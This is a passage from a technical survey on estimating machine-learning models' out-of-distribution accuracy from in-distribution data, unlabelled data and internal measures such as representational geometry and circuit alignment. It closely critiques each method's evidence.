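Model A is eight points more accurate than model B on both ID and OOD data. On ID data, model A's high confidence lowers its loss because it is rarely wrong. On OOD data it is wrong more often, and each confident mistake adds 4.6 to its total loss, compared with 1.6 for a mistake by model B. The experiment's best OOD checkpoint was also one of the most confident, which fits this explanation. Validation loss may have been a poor selector for Nakai and colleagues for the same reason.

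The experiment covers one small model on one artificial task, on which Transformers are known to have difficulty generalising to longer strings. It shows that perplexity can fail badly under distribution shift, but not how often this happens with large language models on ordinary text. Accuracy avoids the problem where correct answers are available.

Perplexity can also be low when a long output is wrong, because it averages over all the symbols. If a model copying 1,000 digits gives the correct digit a probability of almost 1 everywhere except in one place, where it gives 0.001, the copy is wrong but the log-perplexity is only about 0.007. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of Transformers, if a model confidently copies one sufficiently long string, there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a language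 model from Google, on strings of zeros and on the same strings with a final 1. As the strings grew longer, the two perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed.

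## Does unlabelled OOD data make prediction reliable?

A developer can't tell from ID data alone whether ID accuracy will predict OOD accuracy well on a new source, as it does on FMoW, or not, as on Camelyon17. Unlabelled OOD inputs might help, because the developer can run the model on them and examine its predictions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method of this kind can work for every shift. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) shows that even unlimited unlabelled data does not in general remove the need for some labels. Each method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift.

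### Confidence above a threshold

A model's average confidence is a poor estimate of its OOD accuracy if the model is overconfident, as networks often are on OOD data. Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled ID validation data.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of ID predictions above it equals that accuracy.
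3. Estimate OOD accuracy as the share of OOD predictions above the same threshold.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten validation images right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. ATC can set its threshold at 0.65, because eight predictions are above it, matching the number the model got right. On ten OOD images, the model's confidences are 0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.71, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51, 0.45 and 0.40. Five are above the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%, whereas the average confidence is 68%.

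The estimate is correct as long as the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of right ones below it, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Garg and colleagues prove that these numbers can stay equal when a spurious feature changes. In a simplified version of their model, the robust evidence for the correct class is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The spurious feature adds 4 if it points to the correct class and subtracts 4 if it points to the wrong one. The model is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence grows with the total's absolute value.

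When the spurious feature misleads, the model is wrong on the 40% of examples with robust evidence below 4. If the feature misleads on 10% of ID examples, the ID error is 4%. A threshold of 2 on the size of the total matches this error. Misleading examples fall below that threshold when their robust evidence is between 2 and 6, and these are also 40% of the misleading examples. If the feature misleads on 90% of OOD examples, the true error and the estimate both rise to 36%.

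The balance no longer holds if the robust evidence changes too. If that evidence ranges only from 0 to 5 on the OOD data, the true error is 72%, but ATC estimates 54%.

In tests by Garg and colleagues, ATC's estimates for one network were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on newly collected versions of ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. ATC did much worse on Nonliving-26, a set of object classes built from ImageNet. Its average error there was 10.2 points when the test images showed the same kinds of object as the training images, and 20.1 when they showed new kinds within each class.

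### Agreement between models

Agreement, the rate at which two models predict the same label, can also be measured without labelled data. Using their rate of disagreement as an estimate of their error is too optimistic if they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead use how agreement changes between ID and OOD data. They found that when ID and OOD accuracy fall along a line, the ID and OOD agreement between pairs of neural networks falls along almost the same line. OOD accuracy can then be estimated in three steps.

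1. For every pair of models in a pool, measure agreement on the ID data and on the OOD data.
2. Transform both with the probit function and fit a line.
3. Use this line to convert each model's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

On FMoW, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, and the accuracy line has a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163. For a model with 60% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives an OOD accuracy of 54.8% and the accuracy line gives 53.1%. The developer can compute the agreement line without any OOD labels.

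This version can't improve model selection, because a rising line ranks the models in the same order as ID accuracy does. A second version also uses each model's agreement with the others on the OOD data, and finds the accuracies that best fit all the pairs of models. It needs at least three models, but these can be checkpoints from a single training run. Its average error was at most 2.1 points on seven of the eight data sets with a clear linear relation.

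A poor linear fit for OOD agreement, which developers can measure without labels, can also warn them that the method's estimates may be unreliable. On Camelyon17, the fitted line explained only 23% of the variation in OOD agreement, and the corresponding figure for accuracy was 26%. The second version's estimates there were off by 5.5 points on average, although ATC's were off by 11.9.

### Invariance to small changes

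A third approach tests whether a model's predictions stay the same when its inputs change slightly. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) make ten altered copies of each OOD input and record the share that receives the most common label. If the model labels seven copies of a photograph "waterbird" and three "landbird", the photograph scores 0.7. The model's score, often called neighbourhood invariance, is the average over all inputs.

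Ng and colleagues tested 3,222 models on images and text. For images, when the copies were made with RandAugment, which applies random combinations of image transformations, the score had a Kendall correlation of 0.750 with OOD accuracy, compared with about 0.54 for ATC. When the copies were only flipped and cropped, the correlation fell to 0.202. A developer therefore has to choose the right kind of alteration without OOD labels to check the choice. The number of copies mattered much less. In a test on product reviews, one copy per input worked almost as well as 100.

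The method also assumes that wrong predictions are unstable under small changes to the image. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them may keep making the same wrong prediction, because most such changes leave the background recognisable.

### Matching the known label proportions

*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses the proportions of the labels to estimate error. Suppose a model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 for four photographs. Its average confidence implies an error of 15%. But if half the birds are waterbirds, its error must be 50%.

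Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assigns labels to the OOD inputs in the same proportions as in the ID data. The penalty for each label is one minus the probability the model gave it, and COT chooses the assignment with the lowest total penalty. In the example, it labels the last two birds as waterbirds. The penalties are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, and their average gives an estimated error of 45%, close to the true 50%. A variant called COTT sets a penalty threshold on ID data, much as ATC does for confidence, and estimates the error as the share of penalties above it.

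On the new kinds of object in Nonliving-26, COTT was off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 19.9 for ATC and 31.4 for average confidence. But COT and COTT both assume that label proportions stay the same. If all four birds were landbirds, the model would be right every time, but COT would still estimate an error of 45%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments whose label proportions do change, COTT was off by 4.7 points and average confidence by 1.5.

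### ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* tested all these approaches on the same models. It covers 1,444 trained models, 29 OOD data sets and 10 methods. Most of the other methods summarise how confident a model's predictions are or how widely they spread over the classes. For each data set, the benchmark computes Spearman's rho between a method's scores and the models' OOD accuracy. The table shows results for ten of the data sets.

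| OOD data | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Invariance | COTT | Average of all ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.818 | 0.990 | 0.746 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.705 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Data collection | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.845 | 0.986 | 0.565 |
| PACS | Artistic style | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.636 | 0.553 |
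| RxRx1 (cell images) | Laboratory batch | 0.983 | 0.979 | −0.538 | 0.979 | 0.305 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.513 | 0.668 | 0.185 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0.355 | −0.062 | 0.157 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group only | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.194 | −0.883 | 0.059 |
| CelebA (faces) | Worst group only | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.027 | −0.825 | 0.042 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst group only | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.853 | −0.248 |

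Most of the methods do well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies used most often, but badly on several natural shifts. One of the ten methods, an energy score, distorts the averages because it ranks models in nearly the reverse order on many data sets, with a rho of −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C. Without it, the average rho values are 0.921 for CIFAR-10-C, 0.228 for Terra Incognita, 0.085 for CelebA and −0.335 for CheXpert, so the contrast is even larger.

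Over all 29 data sets, ATC has an average rho of 0.68, agreement 0.67 and COTT 0.59. ATC's lowest rho on any data set is −0.095, on frames from videos, while the other three methods in the table all fall below −0.6 on at least one. A developer could have anticipated agreement's failure on Camelyon17 by first checking whether agreement fell along a line. COTT does best of the four on that data set, but its rho of 0.668 is still below the 0.7 that *ODP-Bench* counts as effective.

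A high rho doesn't show that the unlabelled data added anything, because ID accuracy is not among the ten methods compared. On ImageNet-V2, where ID accuracy almost determines OOD accuracy, the top four methods all had a rho above 0.95. They were agreement, ATC, COTT and a method that subtracts the drop in confidence from ID accuracy. All four use labelled ID data to measure or match the model's accuracy. COT, which uses only the proportions of the ID labels, had a rho of 0.357. Much of the top four's success on this data set may therefore come from ID accuracy. A test like the one by Wenzel and colleagues, which removes what ID accuracy already explains, would show whether it does.

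### Why some rankings reverse

For the three data sets at the bottom of the table, the test images come only from the group on which models usually do worst: waterbirds on land, men with blond hair and women who are ill. *ODP-Bench* suggests that spurious features make networks overconfident on such groups. Most blond people in CelebA's training images are women, so a network learns to associate blond hair with women and confidently labels blond men as not blond. A method based on confidence then overestimates the network's accuracy. Other methods could fail for the same reason, because networks that share a spurious feature may agree on the wrong answer, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*.

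To check this explanation, the benchmark's researchers tested each of the seven categories in PACS separately. A single category is also a subgroup, but it has no strong spurious correlation. They used the five methods that don't need a variety of labels, including ATC, agreement and invariance. The average rho for these methods ranged from 0.637 to 0.786 across the categories. On the worst groups, their average was 0.29 for Waterbirds, 0.28 for CelebA and −0.50 for CheXpert.

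The check makes it unlikely that these methods fail just because every test image has the same correct label. It is weaker evidence that spurious features are the cause, since drawings and photographs of objects differ from faces and X-rays in many other ways. The researchers also did not measure overconfidence in this test. But NICO++ fits the spurious-feature explanation. Its backgrounds change a lot, but according to *ODP-Bench* the relation between images and labels changes relatively little, and nine of the ten methods have a rho above 0.7.

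The optimal-transport methods fail on the worst groups for a simpler reason: they treat a change in label proportions as error. If every test image shows a waterbird, a perfect model predicts "waterbird" every time. Its predictions are then far from the ID label proportions, so COT estimates a high error. A model that wrongly labels some of the birds as landbirds can match those proportions better and get a lower estimate. COT's rho on Waterbirds is −0.960, which means it ranks the models in almost the reverse of their true order. *ODP-Bench* acknowledges that this comparison may be unfair, because COT and COTT were not designed for large changes in label proportions.

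The exact values for these groups are also uncertain. The CelebA test set has only 180 images. The 30 networks for each of the three data sets come from six combinations of architecture and pretraining, each trained with five random seeds, so a correlation over the 30 networks may mostly reflect how those six combinations rank.

### How a weak method can look strong

Some earlier studies reported correlations close to 1 for methods that do much worse in *ODP-Bench*. The paper points out that these studies often computed the correlation only among models with the same architecture, where most correlations were above 0.95. Developers usually choose from a more varied pool, and models with different architectures can differ in confidence at the same accuracy.

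An invented example shows the effect. Three networks of one architecture have average confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and OOD accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. Three networks of a less confident architecture have average confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and OOD accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. Rho is 1 within each architecture but 0.2 across all six networks, and the most confident network is not the most accurate.

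Results can also change from one varied pool of models to another. The nuclear norm is a score that is high when a model's predictions are confident and spread over many classes. On ImageNet-V2, *ODP-Bench* reports a rho of 0.260 for this score across 109 public models, while *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* reports 0.939 across a different, larger collection.

R² can also mislead, because it measures how well a line fits the points but not whether the line rises or falls. For the paintings in PACS, the energy score has an R² of 0.881 and a rho of −0.911. The fit is good, but models with higher scores are nearly always less accurate, so a developer who picked the model with the highest score would probably get one of the worst.

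COT estimates error, so it should fall as accuracy rises, and reversing its sign is safe. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* reverses the sign before reporting COT's results. The energy score's direction is less dependable, since its rho is negative on most data sets but 0.535 on CheXpert.

A few outliers can also inflate R². On one part of OfficeHome, a data set of everyday objects, a score based on the size of the model's predicted probabilities has an R² of 0.912 but a rho of only 0.475. Several networks with less than 40% accuracy lie far from the rest and largely determine the fitted line.

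A high rho over the whole pool doesn't guarantee a good choice of model. In one NICO++ test, ATC had a rho of 0.952 over all the models but only 0.455 among those it ranked highest.

### How many labels an estimate is worth

A newer method by Li and colleagues adds a second model, such as CLIP, trained on much broader data. For each image, it combines the two models' predicted probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. It then scores how well the original model's prediction matches the combined probabilities, and estimates the error from these scores using a threshold set on ID data.

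Over 18 test settings, the new method's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for COTT and about 8.5 for ATC. It was the most accurate in only 6 of the 18. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while estimates based on average confidence were off by 2.0. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, which suggests that much of the method's accuracy does not come from CLIP's predictions.

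An estimate from only 30 to 40 randomly chosen labelled examples would have a similar average error, about 6.5 points, if the model's true accuracy is between 50 and 70%. On FMoW, a favourable data set, the agreement method's average error was 1.3 points, which would take roughly 800 to 950 labelled examples to match. A developer who can label only a few dozen examples can use them to check whether an estimate from unlabelled data is badly wrong, but not to detect an error of only a few points.

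## Do measurements inside the network predict better?

Most of the measures so far come from a network's weights, loss or predictions. Two networks can have nearly the same accuracy and confidence but process images very differently, and the difference may only matter on OOD data. Two papers from 2026 therefore measure what happens inside the network. The first describes how a network arranges the images of each class, and the second compares the parts of the network that drive its predictions in different domains. Each measure predicted OOD performance better than ID accuracy did in the paper that introduced it.

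### The shape of class point clouds

Just before its last layer, a classifier represents each image as a long list of numbers called features. If these numbers are treated as the coordinates of a point, the images of one class form a cloud. The last layer separates the clouds with flat boundaries, which is easier if the clouds are compact and far apart.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the clouds with three quantities. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud extends. The effective radius R is a cloud's size relative to its centre's distance from the origin. The utility U runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the variation within classes without making the classes easier to separate. All three give extra weight to the points that matter most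 for telling the classes apart.

A simpler relative of the effective dimension, the participation ratio, ignores the other classes. If a cloud has variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along its main directions, then

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Four variances of 1 give a ratio of 4. Variances of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same total but give a ratio of only 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

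For P classes, the three quantities combine into

N = P · D / (U · (1 + 1/R²)).

N measures how hard the classes are to separate. It is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries have at least an even chance of separating the classes after a random projection of the features. With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and U = 0.9, N is about 11, and halving D halves N.

A low effective dimension therefore makes the training classes easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that networks with lower effective dimension and utility did worse on new classes. Suppose a network that sorts waterbirds from landbirds maps all waterbirds to nearly the same point. That suits its task, but its features no longer distinguish a duck from a gull. A less compressed network may still represent beak shape, which a new classifier could use to tell them apart.

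Untrained networks have a very high dimension but generalise badly, so a high dimension alone does not indicate good generalisation. Comparing dimensions only makes sense between trained networks with similar ID accuracy.

### Testing on new classes

Chou and colleagues trained several convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random seed for each. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% in-distribution test accuracy.

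They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its features. The probe classified images from either CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, or ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. They used the probe's test accuracy to measure OOD performance.

Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio, all computed from ID images, correlated strongly with probe accuracy across the architectures. ID accuracy correlated with it only weakly and inconsistently, partly because the networks were chosen to have similar ID accuracy, so it varied too little to predict much. Developers often have to choose between networks like these, and here the geometric measures were more useful than ID accuracy for doing so.

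### Paired ImageNet weights

The second test used networks trained by others. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, offers two sets of weights for each of 20 architectures. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy, often because its developers used more augmentation or regularisation. Chou and colleagues predicted that one set would transfer better if its effective dimension and utility were both higher by more than the combined standard errors. Otherwise they made no prediction. They checked the predictions with linear probes on nine data sets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

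ID accuracy was badly misleading for one of the smaller networks. Its newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered probe accuracy from 88.3% to 79.2% on flowers and from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft. The effective dimension also fell, from 11.4 to 9.2.

The paper reports that 92 of 126 predictions (73.0%) were correct, compared with 37.2% for ID accuracy, but the two percentages seem to cover different sets of comparisons. The text mentions predictions for 15 architectures, 14 in favour of the older weights and one in favour of the newer, which would give 135 predictions across the nine data sets. The paper's table lists only 14 architectures, 13 of them with a prediction for the older weights, and this matches the total of 126. The 37.2% for ID accuracy matches 67 correct out of 180, the number of comparisons for all 20 architectures.

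The table's probe accuracies allow a comparison on the same 14 architectures.

| How to choose between the two sets of weights | Correct out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ID accuracy, which always means the newer weights | 40 (32%) |

In the one remaining comparison, the two sets of weights had the same accuracy to two decimal places.

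ID accuracy does even worse on this set than the paper reports. But the geometric rule gets only seven more comparisons right than always choosing the older weights would, and all seven come from the one architecture for which it selected the newer weights. Still, a developer could not have known in advance that the older weights would usually transfer better, and the rule predicted this correctly from ID data. However, the 126 comparisons are far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures belong to the RegNet family, so the result may largely reflect one change in how PyTorch's developers trained these networks.

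The rule also did badly on the two largest vision transformers, where it was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons. A developer would be most likely to consider these two networks, because they were the most accurate in the table on ImageNet and on most of the nine data sets.

Other measures of compression did about as well. Chou and colleagues tried the participation ratio, the number of directions with non-negligible variance, and two measures of how tightly each class clusters. Used alone or in pairs, these and the original two measures predicted correctly 62% to 76% of the time. The evidence therefore supports a general link between compression and poor transfer more than it supports any particular way of measuring it.

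The advantage also shrank when the whole network was fine-tuned. On flowers or cars, the older and newer weights reached similar accuracy, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

### When the classes stay the same

A linear probe tests whether a network's features contain enough information to learn new classes from labelled examples, whereas ordinary OOD accuracy measures whether the network's existing decisions stay correct when the inputs change. A network that maps every waterbird to the same point may be useless for telling ducks from gulls, but it could still classify blurred photographs of waterbirds very accurately if it maps them to that point too.

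Chou and colleagues found such a difference on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. ID accuracy was the best predictor there, though not for every corruption, and the geometric patterns varied with the type of corruption. They conclude that the link between compression and poor performance is specific to new classes. Their results suggest that ID accuracy is the better predictor when a model will be used on the same classes under a covariate shift.

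Even for new classes, the measure is mainly useful when the classes are not yet known or there are too many candidate networks to test. Otherwise, a developer can train a probe on each candidate and compare the results.

### Comparing circuits across domains

The second proposal does keep the classes the same. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's circuits, the small sets of connected units that most affect its predictions for a class. If a network uses the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs and in paintings, it may also recognise them in a new style.

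They find the circuits in four steps.

1. Take a pretrained network, freeze it, and add small trainable modules called adapters to several layers. Train only the adapters and the last layer.
2. For one class in one domain, switch off each unit in turn and record how much the score of the correct class changes. Keep the units with the largest effects in each layer.
3. Switch off each of these units again and record how the units kept in the next layer respond. Draw a connection wherever the response exceeds a threshold.
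4. Repeat this for every class and every training domain.

Each circuit is then a graph with weighted connections. A function called a graph kernel scores the similarity of each pair of circuits between 0 and 1. The main results use a treelet kernel, which counts the small tree-shaped patterns that two graphs share.

For two domains, Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in the first domain and the circuit for class j in the second. With c classes, the circuit alignment score is

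score = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ.

This is the average similarity for the same class minus the average similarity for different classes. The table covers three invented networks with two classes, waterbirds (W) and landbirds (L). In each pair of letters, the first is the class in photographs and the second is the class in paintings.

| Network | W–W | L–L | W–L | L–W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
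| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 |

Network A uses similar circuits for the same class in both domains and different circuits for different classes. Network B changes its circuits between domains. Network C keeps them but uses almost the same circuit for both classes. B and C have the same score, but the matrix shows which problem each network has.

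### The test on 48 networks

Banerjee and colleagues applied the score to 48 combinations of architecture, training method and regularisation. The four training methods were ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation, and two methods that push features from different domains to resemble each other. They held out each of the four PACS domains in turn, trained on the other three, and measured OOD accuracy on the held-out domain. They repeated this on Office-Home and on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles.

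They compared the score with several other measures, including three that compare activations, the values that a network's units take for given inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) records how similar each pair of inputs is in one representation, does the same in another, and compares the two sets of similarities. With X and Y as the two sets of activations, one row per input and each column centred on zero, the linear version is

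CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each representation has only one feature, CKA is the squared correlation between the two. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the rank order of the distances between inputs. SVCCA first discards directions with little variance, then looks for combinations of the remaining features that correlate across the two representations.

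| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment, treelet kernel | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Circuit alignment, random-walk kernel | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| ID validation accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

All figures are Spearman correlations with OOD accuracy. Comparing circuits predicts OOD accuracy much better than ID accuracy does when the treelet kernel is used, but only slightly better with the random-walk kernel, which counts shared paths through the two graphs. A third kernel scored between them, at 0.82 on PACS. Circuits can be compared with any of these kernels, so much of the result depends on a technical choice.

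If the treelet figures hold up, the score must add a lot to what ID accuracy alone predicts about OOD accuracy. The paper doesn't report the partial correlation between the score and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy. But the score has a correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy and ID accuracy has one of 0.73, so the partial correlation must be at least about 0.72, however closely the score and ID accuracy are related. This limit is approximate because the reported figures are averages over four test domains. If the score's correlation were 0.75 instead of 0.88, the limit would be only about 0.25.

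The comparison with CKA, SVCCA and RSA shows large differences but is less informative than it looks. These measures usually compare two representations of the same inputs, but photographs and paintings are different inputs, so the CKA result depends on how the photographs and paintings are paired. The paper also describes the inputs to these baselines as embeddings of the circuits in one place and as activations just before the last layer in another. ID accuracy is a better baseline because it has neither problem and did better than all three.

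### Which data the score uses

The method needs labelled images from each training domain, both to train the adapters and to find the circuits, although the paper's abstract describes a prediction from the weights alone. It doesn't need data from the test domain. When sketches were the test domain, Banerjee and colleagues compared circuits between photographs, paintings and cartoons. Comparing the score with validation accuracy is therefore fair, because both use only ID data.

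However, the method also needs a domain label for each image and images from at least two domains. With only one domain, there is nothing to compare, and the paper reports rank correlations of only 0.39 to 0.52. The method would therefore be of little use to a developer whose scans all come from one hospital.

The score can only detect differences between the training domains, so a network can get a high score while relying on a spurious feature that all those domains share.

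### What the guarantee rests on

Banerjee and colleagues also present a proof that ranking networks by the score recovers their ranking by OOD accuracy. The proof has two parts. The first concerns the score's average over all possible domains, which one can only estimate from a sample. If two networks' average scores differ by m, and the difference has variance σ² between domains, then with M randomly drawn domains

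probability of ranking the two wrongly by average score ≤ σ² / (M · m²).

This bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to be from its true value. It holds for any bounded score, including the negative of this one, which would rank the networks in reverse. It can also be very loose with few domains. If m is 0.05 and σ is 0.1, the bound for three domains is 1.33, which is uninformative. Lowering it to 5% would take 80 domains.

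The second part is meant to connect the score to OOD accuracy, but it assumes that whenever one network has higher OOD accuracy than another, it also has a higher average score. A test of the measure has to find out whether this is true. Banerjee and colleagues say that they do not prove the assumption, and they offer the correlations over the 48 networks as evidence for it. If it held for every pair, the exact average scores would have a rank correlation of 1 with OOD accuracy, so the observed 0.88 supports it only as an approximation. Because the guarantee depends on this assumption, it adds nothing to the experimental evidence.

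The paper does give a theoretical argument that a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must have circuits that are similar across domains for the same class and distinct for different classes. One premise is that any two domains share some inputs of each class. This is doubtful for PACS, since a photograph of a dog isn't also a sketch of one, and the paper's own analysis found almost no overlap between the features of photographs and sketches.

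The argument also depends on a kernel that treats two circuits as similar if they compute the same function. But the paper's case against CKA is that it fails to distinguish circuits that produce the same activations in different ways. A kernel that did distinguish them could give a low score to a network that recognises dogs perfectly in both photographs and sketches but uses a different circuit for each.

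### How far to trust the correlations

Two checks in the paper support the score. Circuits extracted from different images of the same PACS domain had an average dissimilarity of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different domains, so the differences between domains are not just noise. The networks did cluster by training method, but the score also ranked networks well within a single method, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, so it was not merely separating ordinary training from invariant risk minimisation.

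The correlation depended on the number of units kept per layer, and the headline figures use the number that gave the highest correlation on each benchmark. The choice made little difference on PACS, where keeping 16 to 164 units gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.88, but on DomainNet the correlation was 0.60 with 10 units and 0.79 with 164. Banerjee and colleagues describe choosing the number by finding where adding units stops improving a circuit's accuracy, which leads to similar values.

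The paper's main text describes measuring each network's accuracy on the held-out domain, but a footnote attributes the true OOD accuracies to the repository of DomainBed, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built. The test is valid only if the score and the accuracy come from the same network. The pool is also unusual because invariant risk minimisation consistently beat ordinary training in it, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method that clearly did. The significance tests used only 10 random permutations, so under the usual calculation the smallest p-value they could produce is 1/11, or about 0.09.

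### SMAD, a measure of the wider loss landscape

A third proposal measures the loss landscape over a wider region than sharpness does. Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *Landscaper*, calculate the loss on a grid of points around the trained weights, along the directions of greatest curvature. They find each local minimum on the grid and the saddle, or pass, where its basin joins another. The saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD) is the average over these basins of

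(height of the saddle above the minimum / range of the loss) × (share of grid points in the basin).

A low SMAD means that the landscape has no large, deep basins separated by high barriers. Unlike sharpness, SMAD can therefore be low for a network in a steep valley, if that valley is not one of many.

The evidence that SMAD predicts OOD performance comes from six versions of a network on one chemistry task, predicting the selectivity of catalysts. The ID data came from published reactions and the OOD data from new experiments. SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.93 with OOD error. But ID error also had a correlation of about 0.90 with OOD error, and the two networks with the lowest ID error also had the lowest OOD error. The shift was also unusually mild, as all six networks had lower errors on the OOD data than on the ID data.

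Chen and colleagues used a formula to predict OOD error from ID error, and report that adding SMAD cut the formula's prediction error from 0.135 to 0.020. They tested it on six networks, predicting each one's OOD error from the other five. Almost all of the 0.135 comes from one network with an unusually high ID error, for which the formula had to extrapolate. Guessing the average OOD error of the other five each time would have given an error of about 0.041. SMAD may still improve the predictions, but six networks are too few to show this. In a separate comparison of two architectures on ten molecular properties, SMAD did not correlate significantly with the difference in their performance.

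### Independent replication

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of any of these three results. The closest independent evidence comes from *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026), which covers 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The effective dimension of the classifiers' final representations had a partial correlation of 0.75 with accuracy, controlling for model size, and the pattern also held for transfer to CIFAR-10.

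This supports the general idea that the geometry of features is related to performance, but it doesn't replicate the earlier finding. Yadav computes effective dimension without labels, so the measure can't separate variation within classes from variation between them. Yadav's main result also concerns ImageNet accuracy itself. Across Yadav's classifiers, a higher dimension went with higher ImageNet accuracy, but in 13 of the 14 pairs listed by Chou and colleagues, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy had the lower dimension. This could be because the studies define dimension differently, or because Yadav compares many architectures while Chou and colleagues compare two versions of the same one.

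In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone uses them to evaluate models. They also warn that several geometric changes can accompany the same failure, so a good prediction does not show which change is responsible. The similar success rates of the compression measures on the ImageNet weights illustrate this problem. The code for all three measures is public, so other researchers could test them on new networks, fixing the kernel and other settings in advance and using ID accuracy as the baseline.

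## Why can a measure and OOD performance come apart?

None of the measures so far has tracked OOD performance under every kind of shift. One reason is that several rules often fit the ID data equally well but can give different predictions on OOD data. Other reasons are statistical, such as a study's choice of models, which can make a measure look better or worse than it is.

### Two models with the same measures

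Suppose two numbers describe each photograph of a bird. The first, x₁, is 1 if the bird is shaped like a waterbird and −1 if it is shaped like a landbird. The second, x₂, is 1 if the background is water and −1 if it is land. The label y is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Every training photograph shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so x₁ = x₂ = y.

A model predicts "waterbird" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Model A has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the shape, while Model B has weights (0, 1), so it uses only the background. In half of the OOD photographs, the shape and background indicate different labels, and the correct label follows the shape.

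| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Margin on every training example | 1 | 1 |
| Training loss (logistic) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness (trace of the Hessian) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| ID accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| OOD accuracy | 100% | 50% |

Any measure that treats the two inputs alike has the same value for models A and B, because swapping x₁ and x₂ turns one model into the other but leaves the ID data unchanged. To tell the models apart, a developer has to know that x₂ describes the background, and the data doesn't include that information.

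Ordinary training doesn't favour model A either. x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, so each gradient descent step changes both weights by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. When shape and background disagree, the input with the larger weight determines the trained model's prediction. With random starting weights, about half the training runs would therefore give 100% OOD accuracy and the other half 50%.

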